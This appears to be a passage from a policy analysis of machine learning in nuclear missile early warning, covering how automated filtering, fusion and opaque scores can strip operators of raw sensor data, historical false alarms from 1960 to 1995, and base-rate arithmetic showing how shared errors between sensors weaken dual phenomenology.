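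Operators can recover the lost data only if the satellites store it. Mobility Engineering's *Solid-State Data Recorders for SDA's Tranche 3 Tracking Layer Satellites* reports that the manufacturer L3Harris uses data recorders on its tracking satellites in all four batches, but not what they hold or for how long. Ten minutes of frames from the sensor in the example would fill 12 gigabytes. If a recorder kept that much, ground controllers could request the few seconds around a doubtful detection. L3Harris (2023) also describes pointing modes that controllers can command to get more information about a track. These modes provide new measurements of a missile still in flight, but cannot recover data from the moment of launch.

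SBIRS frames still come down, so for now the low-orbit design adds a set of tracks that are hard to check without removing anything crews already had. That may change with the planned shift to dispersed satellites in lower orbits, which Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) describes. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) reports the latest large order. GAO refers to the on-board software only as algorithms, so it may contain no machine learning. The Space Development Agency's *POET Overview* describes an orbital test, for a different mission, of more ambitious software that recognizes targets automatically and fuses data from several sources on board. A warning satellite built that way could send down only a conclusion, without the separate tracks.

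### Filtering and fusion on the ground

If a filter such as False Track Reduction removes low-scoring tracks, the operator sees a shorter list with no sign of what is missing. The loss is easy to reverse if the system keeps the rejected tracks and the frames they came from, but someone needs a reason to look. Moving a track down the list can have the same effect as removing it. If a crew has time to examine only ten tracks and the real missile is fifteenth, they will miss it even though it is on the screen.

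Fusion becomes a problem when a system passes on the result without a record of the data it came from. The low-orbit system does preserve the inputs at one step, where the ground software fuses the two-dimensional tracks and also sends them to users.

If a program averages an infrared score and a radar score, a result of 0.6 could come from two unsure sensors that each scored 0.6, or from an infrared score of 0.95 and a radar score of 0.25. In the second case, the average hides the kind of disagreement that dual phenomenology is supposed to reveal.

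More careful arithmetic can still count the same evidence twice. If the odds of a missile start out even and each of two independent reports multiplies them by 20, the combined odds are 400 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%. If the second report is only a reprocessed copy of the first, the odds should stay at 20 to 1, or 95%. An operator who cannot trace the inputs cannot tell whether the program has made this error. Even a list of the contributing satellites may not be enough. GAO found that several Tracking Layer contractors share one supplier for the infrared payload and the clutter-suppression algorithm, so two satellites from different companies could make the same mistake.

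There is less public evidence about automated fusion than the discussion of it suggests. Saltini and colleagues describe existing warning software that rapidly combines sensor feeds and characterises threats. They assume, based on official priorities and other public hints, that AI-driven fusion will be used to reduce false positives. Their inference is reasonable, but no public document shows a fused American warning output that lacks provenance.

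### Scores that nobody can trace

A trained classifier may work from quantities with ordinary names, such as speed and altitude, or it may learn its own features, which are whatever combinations of the inputs helped to separate the training examples. One learned feature might combine the brightness of 40 pixels over 12 frames, using weights that no engineer chose. The operator sees a score, even if the system keeps every frame. If an engineer printed out all the intermediate numbers, the operator would still not know what a value of 3.7 meant.

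Software can try to explain such a score with a saliency map, which colours each pixel or other input by how strongly a small change in it would change the score. The map can badly mislead someone who reads it as showing which inputs the model relied on. Suppose a classifier adds a brightness value to a climb value and caps the total at 1. A rocket has a value of 1 for each, so the total of 2 becomes a score of 1. A small change in either value leaves the score at 1, so the map marks both as unimportant, even though the score would be zero without them.

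A correct map can also be unhelpful. If it highlights a bright spot at the edge of a cloud, the operator was probably looking there already. The operator needs to know whether the model reacted to the spot's climb, its flicker or its position near a known missile base, and the coloured patch is consistent with all three.

Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing part of what image classifiers had learned with random numbers and drawing the maps again. With some methods the map changed, but others produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture.

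Other kinds of explanation have related problems. A program can fit a simple rule to the classifier's behaviour around one case, but the rule may use altitude where the classifier used location, if the two are correlated in similar cases. A language model can write a fluent justification, but the reason it gives may have had no effect on the score. A stronger test is to alter the input, for instance by blanking out the bright spot, and see whether the score falls. But the blanked frame may be so unlike the training data that the new score means little.

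An operator can still ignore the explanation and judge the frames directly. A good explanation would save time, but with access to the measurements the operator can check the result without relying on the model. Public accounts of American warning software do not describe how it explains learned scores to crews, so this loss is still a projection.

### From the screen to other machines

A track may arrive at the display with dozens of measurements, a list of possible missile types and a score for each, but the display may show only "long-range missile, 0.93". The operator then cannot see whether the track is based on 40 detections or four, or whether the next most likely explanation was a satellite launch or a fire. This loss is the easiest to reverse, since the data usually exists a few processing steps earlier and the label could link to it.

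Suppliers want simpler displays. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) promotes AI that "simplifies what operators see", and quotes the company's Christine Edwards on shifting people's focus from "wrestling with raw data" to understanding the situation. The article is general marketing for missile defence and does not describe a warning crew's screen. When Space Systems Command announced that FORGE's processing software had entered service, it quoted the software's programme manager, a former space operator, on designing "intuitive, mission-relevant tools". Such tools could well let operators open the frames, but the public descriptions do not specify whether they do.

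Some outputs can go directly to other systems without appearing on a screen. GAO describes a service that publishes Tracking Layer tracks in standard message formats and lets military and intelligence users subscribe to them. The Space Development Agency has also connected satellites directly to ships and aircraft over Link 16, a tactical data network used by NATO. A receiving program gets only the information that the message has fields for, so if there is no field for an operator's doubt about the background, the program doesn't receive it.

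These message routes are documented, but public sources do not show a subscriber acting on strategic warning without human review. Saltini and colleagues write that software automatically classifies and escalates initial alerts when data crosses preset thresholds, although an American alert also requires detection by two independent sensor systems. The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation goes further, asking for an option to run fully automatically. If a program acted on a false track, investigators could still find the data in the logs, but by then an interceptor might have been fired, or another country might have seen a commander move forces.

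### Data that others hold, and data nobody can use in time

Devin Elder, a director at Northrop Grumman, told a conference in March 2026 that some agencies have sensors that were designed for other purposes but would help missile defence. According to SpaceNews, he said these agencies do not necessarily want to share raw data, because of classification and "data-control structures", and some prefer to release finished products that they have fully vetted. He also mentioned the separate legal authorities of the military and the intelligence agencies. The warning operator then gets another agency's conclusion without the measurements behind it.

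Elder's company builds systems that combine such data, so it would benefit from more sharing. But the military has described a similar habit in its own ranks. In *SMC creates a remote sensing data laboratory*, the Space and Missile Systems Center, the Space Force's former buying organisation, acknowledged that people sometimes regarded strategic missile warning as a closed community whose sensor data had to be tightly guarded. The laboratory opened in April 2016 to let outside developers work with infrared data. At first they needed a Secret clearance, according to *SMC adds unclassified development space to Remote Sensing Data Lab*. Adding the unclassified space helped developers, but it is little evidence of what operators can open.

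Agencies have defensible reasons to withhold raw data, since it can reveal how sensitive a sensor is and outsiders may misread it. Commercial ownership also limits access. GAO found that one supplier that had worked for a demonstration-satellite contractor could not fully share what it had learned with its next customer because of its earlier contract. With machine-learning software, the withheld material could include the training examples and the model itself. Access to all of this could in principle be restored, but in a crisis that lasts half an hour, permission helps only if someone arranged it beforehand.

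Even an operator that owns the data may be unable to use it fully. The first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite, launched in May 2011, carried a scanning sensor that sweeps the Earth and a staring sensor that watches selected areas. In 2015 the Air Force Secretary, Deborah Lee James, said that problems with the ground system had kept the service from fully using the staring sensor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Staring is Proper*. DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, records that the software integrating the sensor's data entered service in December 2016. For more than five years, the satellites could collect measurements that the warning chain could not fully use. An older GAO review found a similar mismatch elsewhere, with three of eight major space programmes expecting to launch satellites well before their ground systems could make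 full use of them. The SBIRS delay did not involve machine learning, and better software resolved it.

Time is a harder limit, but a crew doesn't have to inspect every track to decide whether an attack is real. If five operators each needed one minute to inspect the frames behind a track, they would take 40 minutes to get through 200 tracks, which is longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. They could check five tracks in one minute, but they would have to choose them well and still know how to read the frames.

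Whether crews will keep that skill is uncertain. Paul Wloszek of L3Harris told the same conference that in older systems people look at thermal signatures and judge whether they are threats, while on-board processing now helps pick out the target. According to the Space Force's fact sheet, the consolidated SBIRS ground system has significantly reduced manpower. Smaller crews with fewer signatures to judge will probably get worse at it, though no public record measures this for warning crews. Some of the expertise may survive at Buckley, in a separate intelligence cell that works beside the space operators. Space and Missile Systems Center's *New Overhead Persistent Infrared Battlespace Awareness Center Begins Operations* describes the two groups delivering products within minutes of an infrared event. That is fast for intelligence work, but an operator may have to release a report sooner.

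### One launch, followed through two chains

Suppose a country launches a single long-range missile of a new type at dawn, from under broken cloud. Its engine burns for three minutes. Two hypothetical warning chains have the same sensors and classifier. In the first, the frames reach the ground, the software keeps rejected tracks and records its sources, and a trained operator can open everything. The second has all eight losses, which makes it worse than any system on the public record.

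| Time after launch | Chain with the data available | Chain with all eight losses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | The plume clears the cloud, and the satellite sends a track and the frames. | The satellite sends a track and overwrites the frames. |
| 1 minute | The classifier has no examples of this type and scores the track 0.3, so it appears low on the list. | The same score keeps the track off the screen. |
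| 2 minutes | On a quiet morning, an operator reaches the track, opens the frames and sees a point of heat climbing away from the cloud. The report is "real launch, type unknown". | A second satellite's track arrives. Fusion raises the score to 0.8, and the screen shows the nearest known type, a short-range missile. |
| 3 minutes | Another agency shares measurements of the same burn. | A message with the wrong type goes automatically to regional users. The other agency is still vetting its product. |
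| 10 minutes | Radar confirms the missile and gives its path. | Radar confirms the missile, but on a path far too long for its label. The operator cannot tell whether the software misjudged the type or merged two objects. |

Both crews learn of the missile within two minutes, but the second crew sends its superiors the wrong range, and therefore the wrong target, for eight minutes until radar corrects the mistake. If the bright point were instead sunlight on the cloud and the classifier still scored it 0.93, the first crew could open the frames, see that the point never leaves the cloud's edge, and hold the report. The second crew would have no way to check the label until radar coverage found no missile.

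The first chain would lose much of its advantage in a large attack, when nobody could work through the list. Its operator might also misread the frames. Repairing only one of the eight steps in the second chain would achieve little. For example, a button that opens the frames is useless if the satellite has overwritten them, and stored frames are hard to find if the fused track does not record which satellite it came from.

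### What machine learning adds

Most of the eight losses can happen without a trained model anywhere in the chain. People never read the full stream, because nobody could look at every frame from even one sensor at ten frames a second. Older software threw data away too, since a fixed brightness threshold discards almost everything it receives. The SBIRS software accepted in August 2019 suppressed more background clutter to find dimmer targets, according to DOT&E, whose account does not mention machine learning. The low-orbit satellites would have the same shortage of link capacity without machine learning.

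Access to raw sensor data meant that when a report looked doubtful, somebody could open the few frames behind it without having to read all the data. Machine learning can make this easier, for instance by finding the relevant ten seconds in an archive.

Replacing a fixed threshold with a trained filter also makes it harder to know in advance what the software will discard. An engineer can tell what a fixed threshold will reject by looking at its value, but has to run a particular track through a trained filter to find out whether the filter would reject it. A slightly different track may produce a different result.

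A trained filter for finished tracks also rejects some that crews used to reject themselves, so crews have less work and less practice in telling a missile from a reflection.

Retraining a filter also makes its decisions harder to reconstruct. It might pass a track in March and reject an identical one in April because its developers had added new examples in between. To find out why an operator never saw the second track, an investigator would need both the saved frames and the exact version of the model that was running that day.

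## What sensor data did in past false alarms

The best-documented false alarms in nuclear early warning are the American ones of 1979 and 1980, which NORAD, the White House, the Senate and GAO all wrote about within months. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely mainly on interviews and later histories. As far as the public record shows, none of the systems used machine learning, but in each case a machine indicated a possible attack and people had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

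These alarms were a tiny share of the total. A table in Barbara Marsh's 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, which Hayes reproduces, counts the American warning conferences by year. Routine missile display conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold. Only six events in the table led to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater's figures for the eighteen months to June 1980 work out to one threat assessment conference for every 37 conferences on possible threats, and one for roughly every 960 display conferences of any kind. The counts do not show which data settled the other cases.

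They also omit some faults. NORAD spokesmen told the two senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these errors before June 1980.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. A later release from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. A test scenario had got into NORAD's live computer system, which automatically sent the warning to the other command posts.

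The fullest account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom, a White House military assistant, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, and that they were right to start the alert. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there had noticed anomalies that could not have been present in a real mass attack. NORAD began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Its display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites had detected no matching launches, though both systems were working normally.

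According to Brown's memo, officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took them eight minutes, and the test data ran for the first three. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's emergency command aircraft, without the President on board.

Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that officers reviewed "the raw data" from the satellites and checked with the radars. Brown describes less detailed reports and displays that came directly from the sensors, probably showing detections or tracks. His memo does not mention anyone opening an image frame or examining a radar return. The officers didn't need to, because they wanted to know whether the sensors had detected anything, and an empty display at the sensor's end was enough to show that they had not. The direct reports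 were valuable because they had not passed through the computer that held the test data.

Low tensions with the Soviet Union also made some officers sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD briefers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false warning very likely almost from the outset, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

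The same history retells a story from Robert Gates's memoirs, in which the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call about a reported attack at 3 a.m. and was a minute from calling the President when he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have the date wrong. The June 1980 alarm came in the middle of the night and fits the story better.

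Investigators never established exactly what went wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not replicate the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, the military set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before it opened, simulated data caused another, smaller alarm in March 1980. During tests of a new West Coast radar, the system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD convened a missile display conference (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events*, 1980).

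### June 1980: a fault after the analysis

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records sudden jumps to totals such as 200 and 2,000, with different numbers at different centres.

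Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers. Only the first reason required sensor data. Officers could recognize the second if they knew what an attack should look like, and could discover the third by telephoning the other posts.

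The investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so when SAC called, NORAD's officers saw correct data on their screen while their equipment sent out false numbers.

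Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that officers kept the incident below that level. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, so the chip is the likely cause but not a certain one.

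NORAD changed the format of the line-testing message and installed a display of everything it sent. It also added programs that traced each message through its preparation, and a cyclic redundancy check, in which a computer calculates a short number from a message before sending it and again on receipt. If the message is altered on the way, the two numbers will probably differ.

SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The new instructions required the officer, in most conditions, to first compare the data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. SAC already had both feeds, but its old procedure had not required anyone to use them before acting.

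### When the sensor had detected something real

Checking the sensor data showed that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were false, because the sensors had detected nothing. Checking the data helps less when a sensor has detected a real object and the software or the crew has misidentified it.

On 5 October 1960, signals from a new American radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had detected the rising Moon. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, which is about a thirtieth of a second for a missile 5,000 kilometres away and two and a half seconds for the Moon. By the time the Moon's echo returns, the radar has sent many more pulses, and it can mistake that echo for a more recent pulse returning from a much closer object. The 99.9%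 figure was meaningless because the designers had not considered the Moon as a possible cause.

Accounts of what ended the moon false alarm are thin. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* reports that NORAD followed procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular-history article, says a NORAD officer named Slemon called off the alert when he heard that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, though the two accounts may both be true.

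A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon made a similar error on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar, one of three on the West Coast, had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom, who had joined the conference call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

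The Senate and GAO reports attribute the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look less probable, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. The later reports may have had better evidence, but they do not explain why the software failed.

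In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the warning system calculated a possible impact area for one of them that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) records in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that NORAD and the Pentagon ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. More measurements of the same missiles had narrowed the estimated impact area.

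The object was also real on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. They had announced the launch in advance, but Forden writes that to Russian radar crews the rocket resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path suited to exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that connected him with his military advisers. Russia also had satellites watching the American missile fields around the clock, and Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no mass attack accompanying the single rocket. His inference is reasonable, but he has no record of what Yeltsin or his officers consulted.

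### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The satellites watched US missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against the black of space and light from clouds would have to pass through a lot of air. That night the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before.

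Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. He later told interviewers that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors because people don't start a war "with only five missiles". He had been trained to expect a massive strike. So he relied on a kind of base rate, the low probability of a five-missile attack before considering what the satellites had reported. His argument was sensible but fragile. If the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the same reasoning would have favored believing the alert, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its own missiles.

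Some retellings add that separate operators, who watched the satellite's picture directly, saw no missile but could not rule one out. Forden does not mention them, and no official Soviet investigation is public, so the detail remains unconfirmed. If it is true, people looked at something close to raw sensor data that night and still could not tell whether a missile had been launched. That is plausible because glare can hide a faint plume, which makes a picture with no visible missile weak evidence that there was no launch. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites in geostationary orbit, apparently to view the same missile fields from a second angle.

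### What settled each alarm

| Alarm | Automated report | What people could consult | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Massive attack, 99.9% certain | The radar site, by telephone | A check of the radar, Khrushchev's whereabouts, or both |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | One submarine-launched missile | Other radars and satellites | Unclear |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Massive attack | Direct satellite and radar reports | No detections by the sensors, in six to eight minutes |
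| Kuril launches, March 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | Further tracking | Impact in Kamchatka, in five minutes |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Direct satellite and radar reports, and the other posts | No detections, an illogical pattern and conflicting displays, in minutes |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Several missiles | Possibly the satellite's picture | Petrov's judgement, probably in under ten minutes |
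| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | One missile on a threatening path | Satellites watching the US missile fields | Probably the satellites, in under ten minutes |

These cases give only limited support to the idea that raw sensor data prevents false alarms from becoming disasters. None of the official American records shows an officer resolving an alarm by inspecting image frames or radar returns, though the check at Thule may have come closest. Reports that bypassed the faulty equipment were decisive in November 1979 and important in June 1980. Dual phenomenology is meant to provide a check from a second kind of sensor, and such a check probably mattered in 1995. Petrov had little to rely on except his judgement, but context may have resolved the Thule alarm and made officers more sceptical in November 1979.

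Raw data would have been most useful at Thule, at Mount Hebo and in 1983, because in all three cases software misinterpreted a real signal. A specialist with the Thule radar's original returns could have tested whether the echoes came from pulses sent seconds earlier, but might not have had time to do so before the supposed missiles were due to arrive.

### If operators had seen only a score

Suppose that in each case the operators had seen a single fused score for the probability of an attack. In November 1979, the score would have depended on where the software calculated it. The test data was inside NORAD's computer, so a score calculated there would probably have been close to 1. The other posts would have received the same score and, without direct reports to contradict it, would have had to telephone the sensor sites one by one. Of these false alarms, this one is the most likely to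 have lasted longer and escalated further.

In June 1980 the missile counts revealed the fault, because no attack goes from two missiles to none to 200. A fault is harder to spot in a model's score, because scores follow much less of a pattern. If the faulty chip had changed a score from 0.00 to 0.22, the new number would have looked plausible. Officers at different posts could still have discovered that their scores disagreed, but only by comparing them.

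With only a score of 0.95, Petrov would not have known whether the system had detected five missiles or five hundred, and his argument relied on that number alone.

In 1995, though, a score might have helped. Good fusion software would have counted the lack of activity at the missile fields as evidence against an attack and lowered the score, perhaps before anyone alerted Yeltsin. Software could also lower the score when only one radar reports a missile. The danger in these examples is that operators would have only the score, without the number of missiles, a list of the sensors or separate access to those sensors.

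### Could machine learning have prevented them?

A trained classifier might have prevented the Mount Hebo alarm. Rocket bodies fall out of orbit often enough to supply training examples, and the software was already supposed to recognise them. A classifier might also have done better with the Kuril launches, since a model trained on earlier Soviet tests could have predicted a landing in Kamchatka. But the same model might learn to treat any launch from a familiar test site as harmless.

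The Thule and 1983 alarms are less promising cases for machine learning because both warning systems were new, even though trained filters are good at removing clutter such as moonrise and sunlit clouds. If the 1983 alignment was the first, a model would have had no recordings of it to learn from. Training could have prevented a second alarm of the same kind, but so could a hand-written rule. The Norwegian rocket was the largest research rocket yet launched from that coast. Passing the advance notice to the radar crews would have been a simpler remedy than any classifier.

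A classifier of sensor data would have made no difference in the June 1980 false alarm. Software that looked for unusual outgoing messages might have caught the fault, but the ordinary error checks that NORAD added afterwards would have caught it too.

Machine learning could have made the November 1979 alarm, which was caused by a test scenario, worse. There are no real examples of a mass nuclear attack, so a model has to learn to recognise one from simulations. A test scenario is also a simulation, so the model might give it a higher score than a real attack, which would contain gaps and oddities that the simulations left out.

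### A small and favourable sample

These seven cases cannot rule out a high failure rate. Even if people got a third of such alarms wrong, they would get seven in a row right about one time in seventeen. The cases are also not a fair sample, because they exclude false alarms that ended badly in other kinds of warning, such as those that led American Patriot missile crews to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003. They leave out most of the later record too. The National Security Archive cites a claim by Bruce Blair, a historian of nuclear command, that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts.

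Circumstances also favoured the crews. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them or if relations had been worse. Tests would have given the sensors real launches to detect, and worse relations would have made officers more willing to believe the warnings.

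All seven alarms were false, so a crew that dismissed every warning without checking would have been right every time. These cases therefore can't show whether the people who rejected the reports would have accepted a true one. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem in 1980 when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that came after stray data. On 3 June the officers correctly decided within minutes that the missiles were not real, but the senators found "an air of confusion" afterwards, while staff at the posts were still looking for the source.

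## How a learned threat assessment goes wrong

Real attacks are very rare, and real missiles are far less common than false tracks, which limits how much operators can infer from a trained classifier's score. A classifier that correctly identifies 99% of missiles and 99% of everything else can still be wrong about most of the tracks it labels as missiles.

### Base rates

The reason is the base rate, which is how common an event is before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Let M stand for "this track is a real missile", N for "it is not", and E for the evidence, such as a high score from a classifier. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the chance of a real missile once the evidence is in:

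P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) ÷ P(E)

The same rule holds with N in place of M. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves something simpler:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are P(M) ÷ P(N), the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is P(E given M) ÷ P(E given N), which is how many times more often the evidence appears with a real missile than without one. Evidence that appears equally often in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

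For the SBIRS satellites, Sodders gives about 1,200 false alarms for each real event, so the prior odds that a track is real are 1 to 1,200, and real tracks make up 0.08% of the total. Suppose the satellites' false-track filter keeps every real track and removes 80% of the false ones. A real track is then five times as likely as a false one to survive, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds improve to 1 to 240, and real tracks make up 0.4% of what remains. Crews have much less to read, but an operator who took a track's survival as proof of a missile would be wrong 240 times out of 241. With the same prior odds, the 99% classifier's likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of about 1 to 12, so about 92% of the tracks it labelled as missiles would be false.

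The published figures do not fit together, though. Sodders also counts more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. If 1,200 of every 1,201 were false, only about five a month would be real launches. Other counts are much higher. Shafran (2026), in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, an official article, says the centre processed more than 7,700 missile events in about two years, or roughly 320 a month. A squadron commander told C4ISRNET (2021) that the count for 2020 had reached about 1,000, or about 80 a month. Missile use has grown since Sodders wrote in 2023, but even the 2020 count is far above five a month. The 1,200 and the 6,500 probably count different things. The ratio may cover every track the software forms, while the monthly total covers only the events that crews follow up. If 6,500 events a month included 320 launches, there would be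 about 19 false events for each real one, and cutting the false events by 80% would raise the real share from 5% to about 21%. That would give crews a far more trustworthy list than the same cut would at 1,200 false events to one, so the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tracks it refers to.

The base rate can also change within an hour. Launches usually come singly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, but on 13 April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones towards Israel. Suppose developers had tuned a score to give correct probabilities when false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1. A track that scores 0.05 then has odds of 1 to 19 of being real. During a barrage, false tracks might outnumber real ones by only 10 to 1, which would make the prior odds 120 times higher. The same evidence would then give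 odds of about 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Software that hid every track scoring below 0.1 would hide some that were very probably missiles.

Correcting the score for new prior odds takes one multiplication, but choosing those odds is harder. If the software estimates them from its own recent output, a burst of false tracks will raise the scores of later false tracks.

### A missile is not yet an attack

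National leaders need to know whether a missile is part of an attack, which even a perfect missile detector could not determine. None of the 7,700 missile events in Shafran's count was a nuclear attack on the United States, and the centre also processed 190 space launches in the same period. According to a Stars and Stripes report on a competition among Army missile-warning crews, most alerts at the crews' stations are not valid, and the few real missiles are usually harmless, such as satellite launches.

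Strategic Command's 2011 instruction has one category for missile events that could threaten North America, US forces or allies, another for those that could not, and a third for planned American and Canadian launches. Hayes quotes its classes of domestic and cooperative launch, one of which covers research rockets that officers do not expect the sensors to detect, although detection is possible.

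On 25 March 2019, the United States launched an unarmed intercontinental missile from the Marshall Islands to test its defences. According to the Washington Examiner's *North Korea's big nuke doesn't scare the 100th Missile Defense Brigade*, Biart, the deputy director of a crew in Colorado, turned to an engineer at the test site to make sure it was not a real attack. He said the launch looked very similar to what the crew saw in training. The sensors had worked correctly, and opening the image frames would only have confirmed that the missile was real. The crew had to learn that it was not an attack from a person who knew about the test.

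This limits what raw sensor data can show. Frames and radar returns can confirm that a plume is real, and the trajectory can show where the missile is going, but neither records why someone fired it. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context to judge a threat. Developers could give software some of that context, such as test schedules and intelligence reports, but operators would then have more to check, much of it from outside the warning chain.

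### What two agreeing sensors are worth

The main protection against mistaking a fault for an attack is dual phenomenology. An example with invented numbers shows how strong this protection can be and how easily it weakens. Suppose that, before any sensor reports, the odds that an attack is under way are 1 to 10 million. Two sensor channels each detect every attack, and each gives a false alarm with probability 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure the real prior odds of an attack.

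Suppose each channel is certain to report an attack if there is one and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting one if there isn't. A report from one channel then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 10 million beforehand, that report raises them to 1 to 1,000, so it is still almost certainly a false alarm. If a second channel also reports an attack, and the two channels' errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 100 million. The odds become 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 91%.

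Now suppose that the channels share some software, which causes 1% of one channel's false alarms to appear in the other as well. When the first channel gives a false alarm, the chance that the second does too is then slightly more than 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000. Both give a false alarm together about once in a million times, compared with once in 100 million if they were independent. The combined likelihood ratio falls to about one million, and the odds of an attack fall to about 1 to 10.

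| Share of one channel's false alarms that the other repeats through a common cause | Odds of an attack when both report one | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about even | 48% |
| 1% | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 10% | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| All | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing. Making the channels independent helps more than making the sensors better. If engineers cut both channels' false alarm rates tenfold but left the 1% overlap, agreement would give only even odds that an alarm is real. If they instead removed the overlap and left the false alarm rates unchanged, the odds would be 10 to 1.

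A fusion program that assumes the channels are independent multiplies the two ratios and displays 91% for every row of the table. To tell whether the figure should be 9%, an operator would have to check data from before the channels' shared processing steps.

Independent sensors also do not protect against mistaking a non-hostile missile launch for an attack. Infrared and radar could both correctly detect a test missile like the one in 2019, but their agreement would not be evidence of hostile intent. In the example, such launches belong in the overlap because they set off both channels for the same reason.

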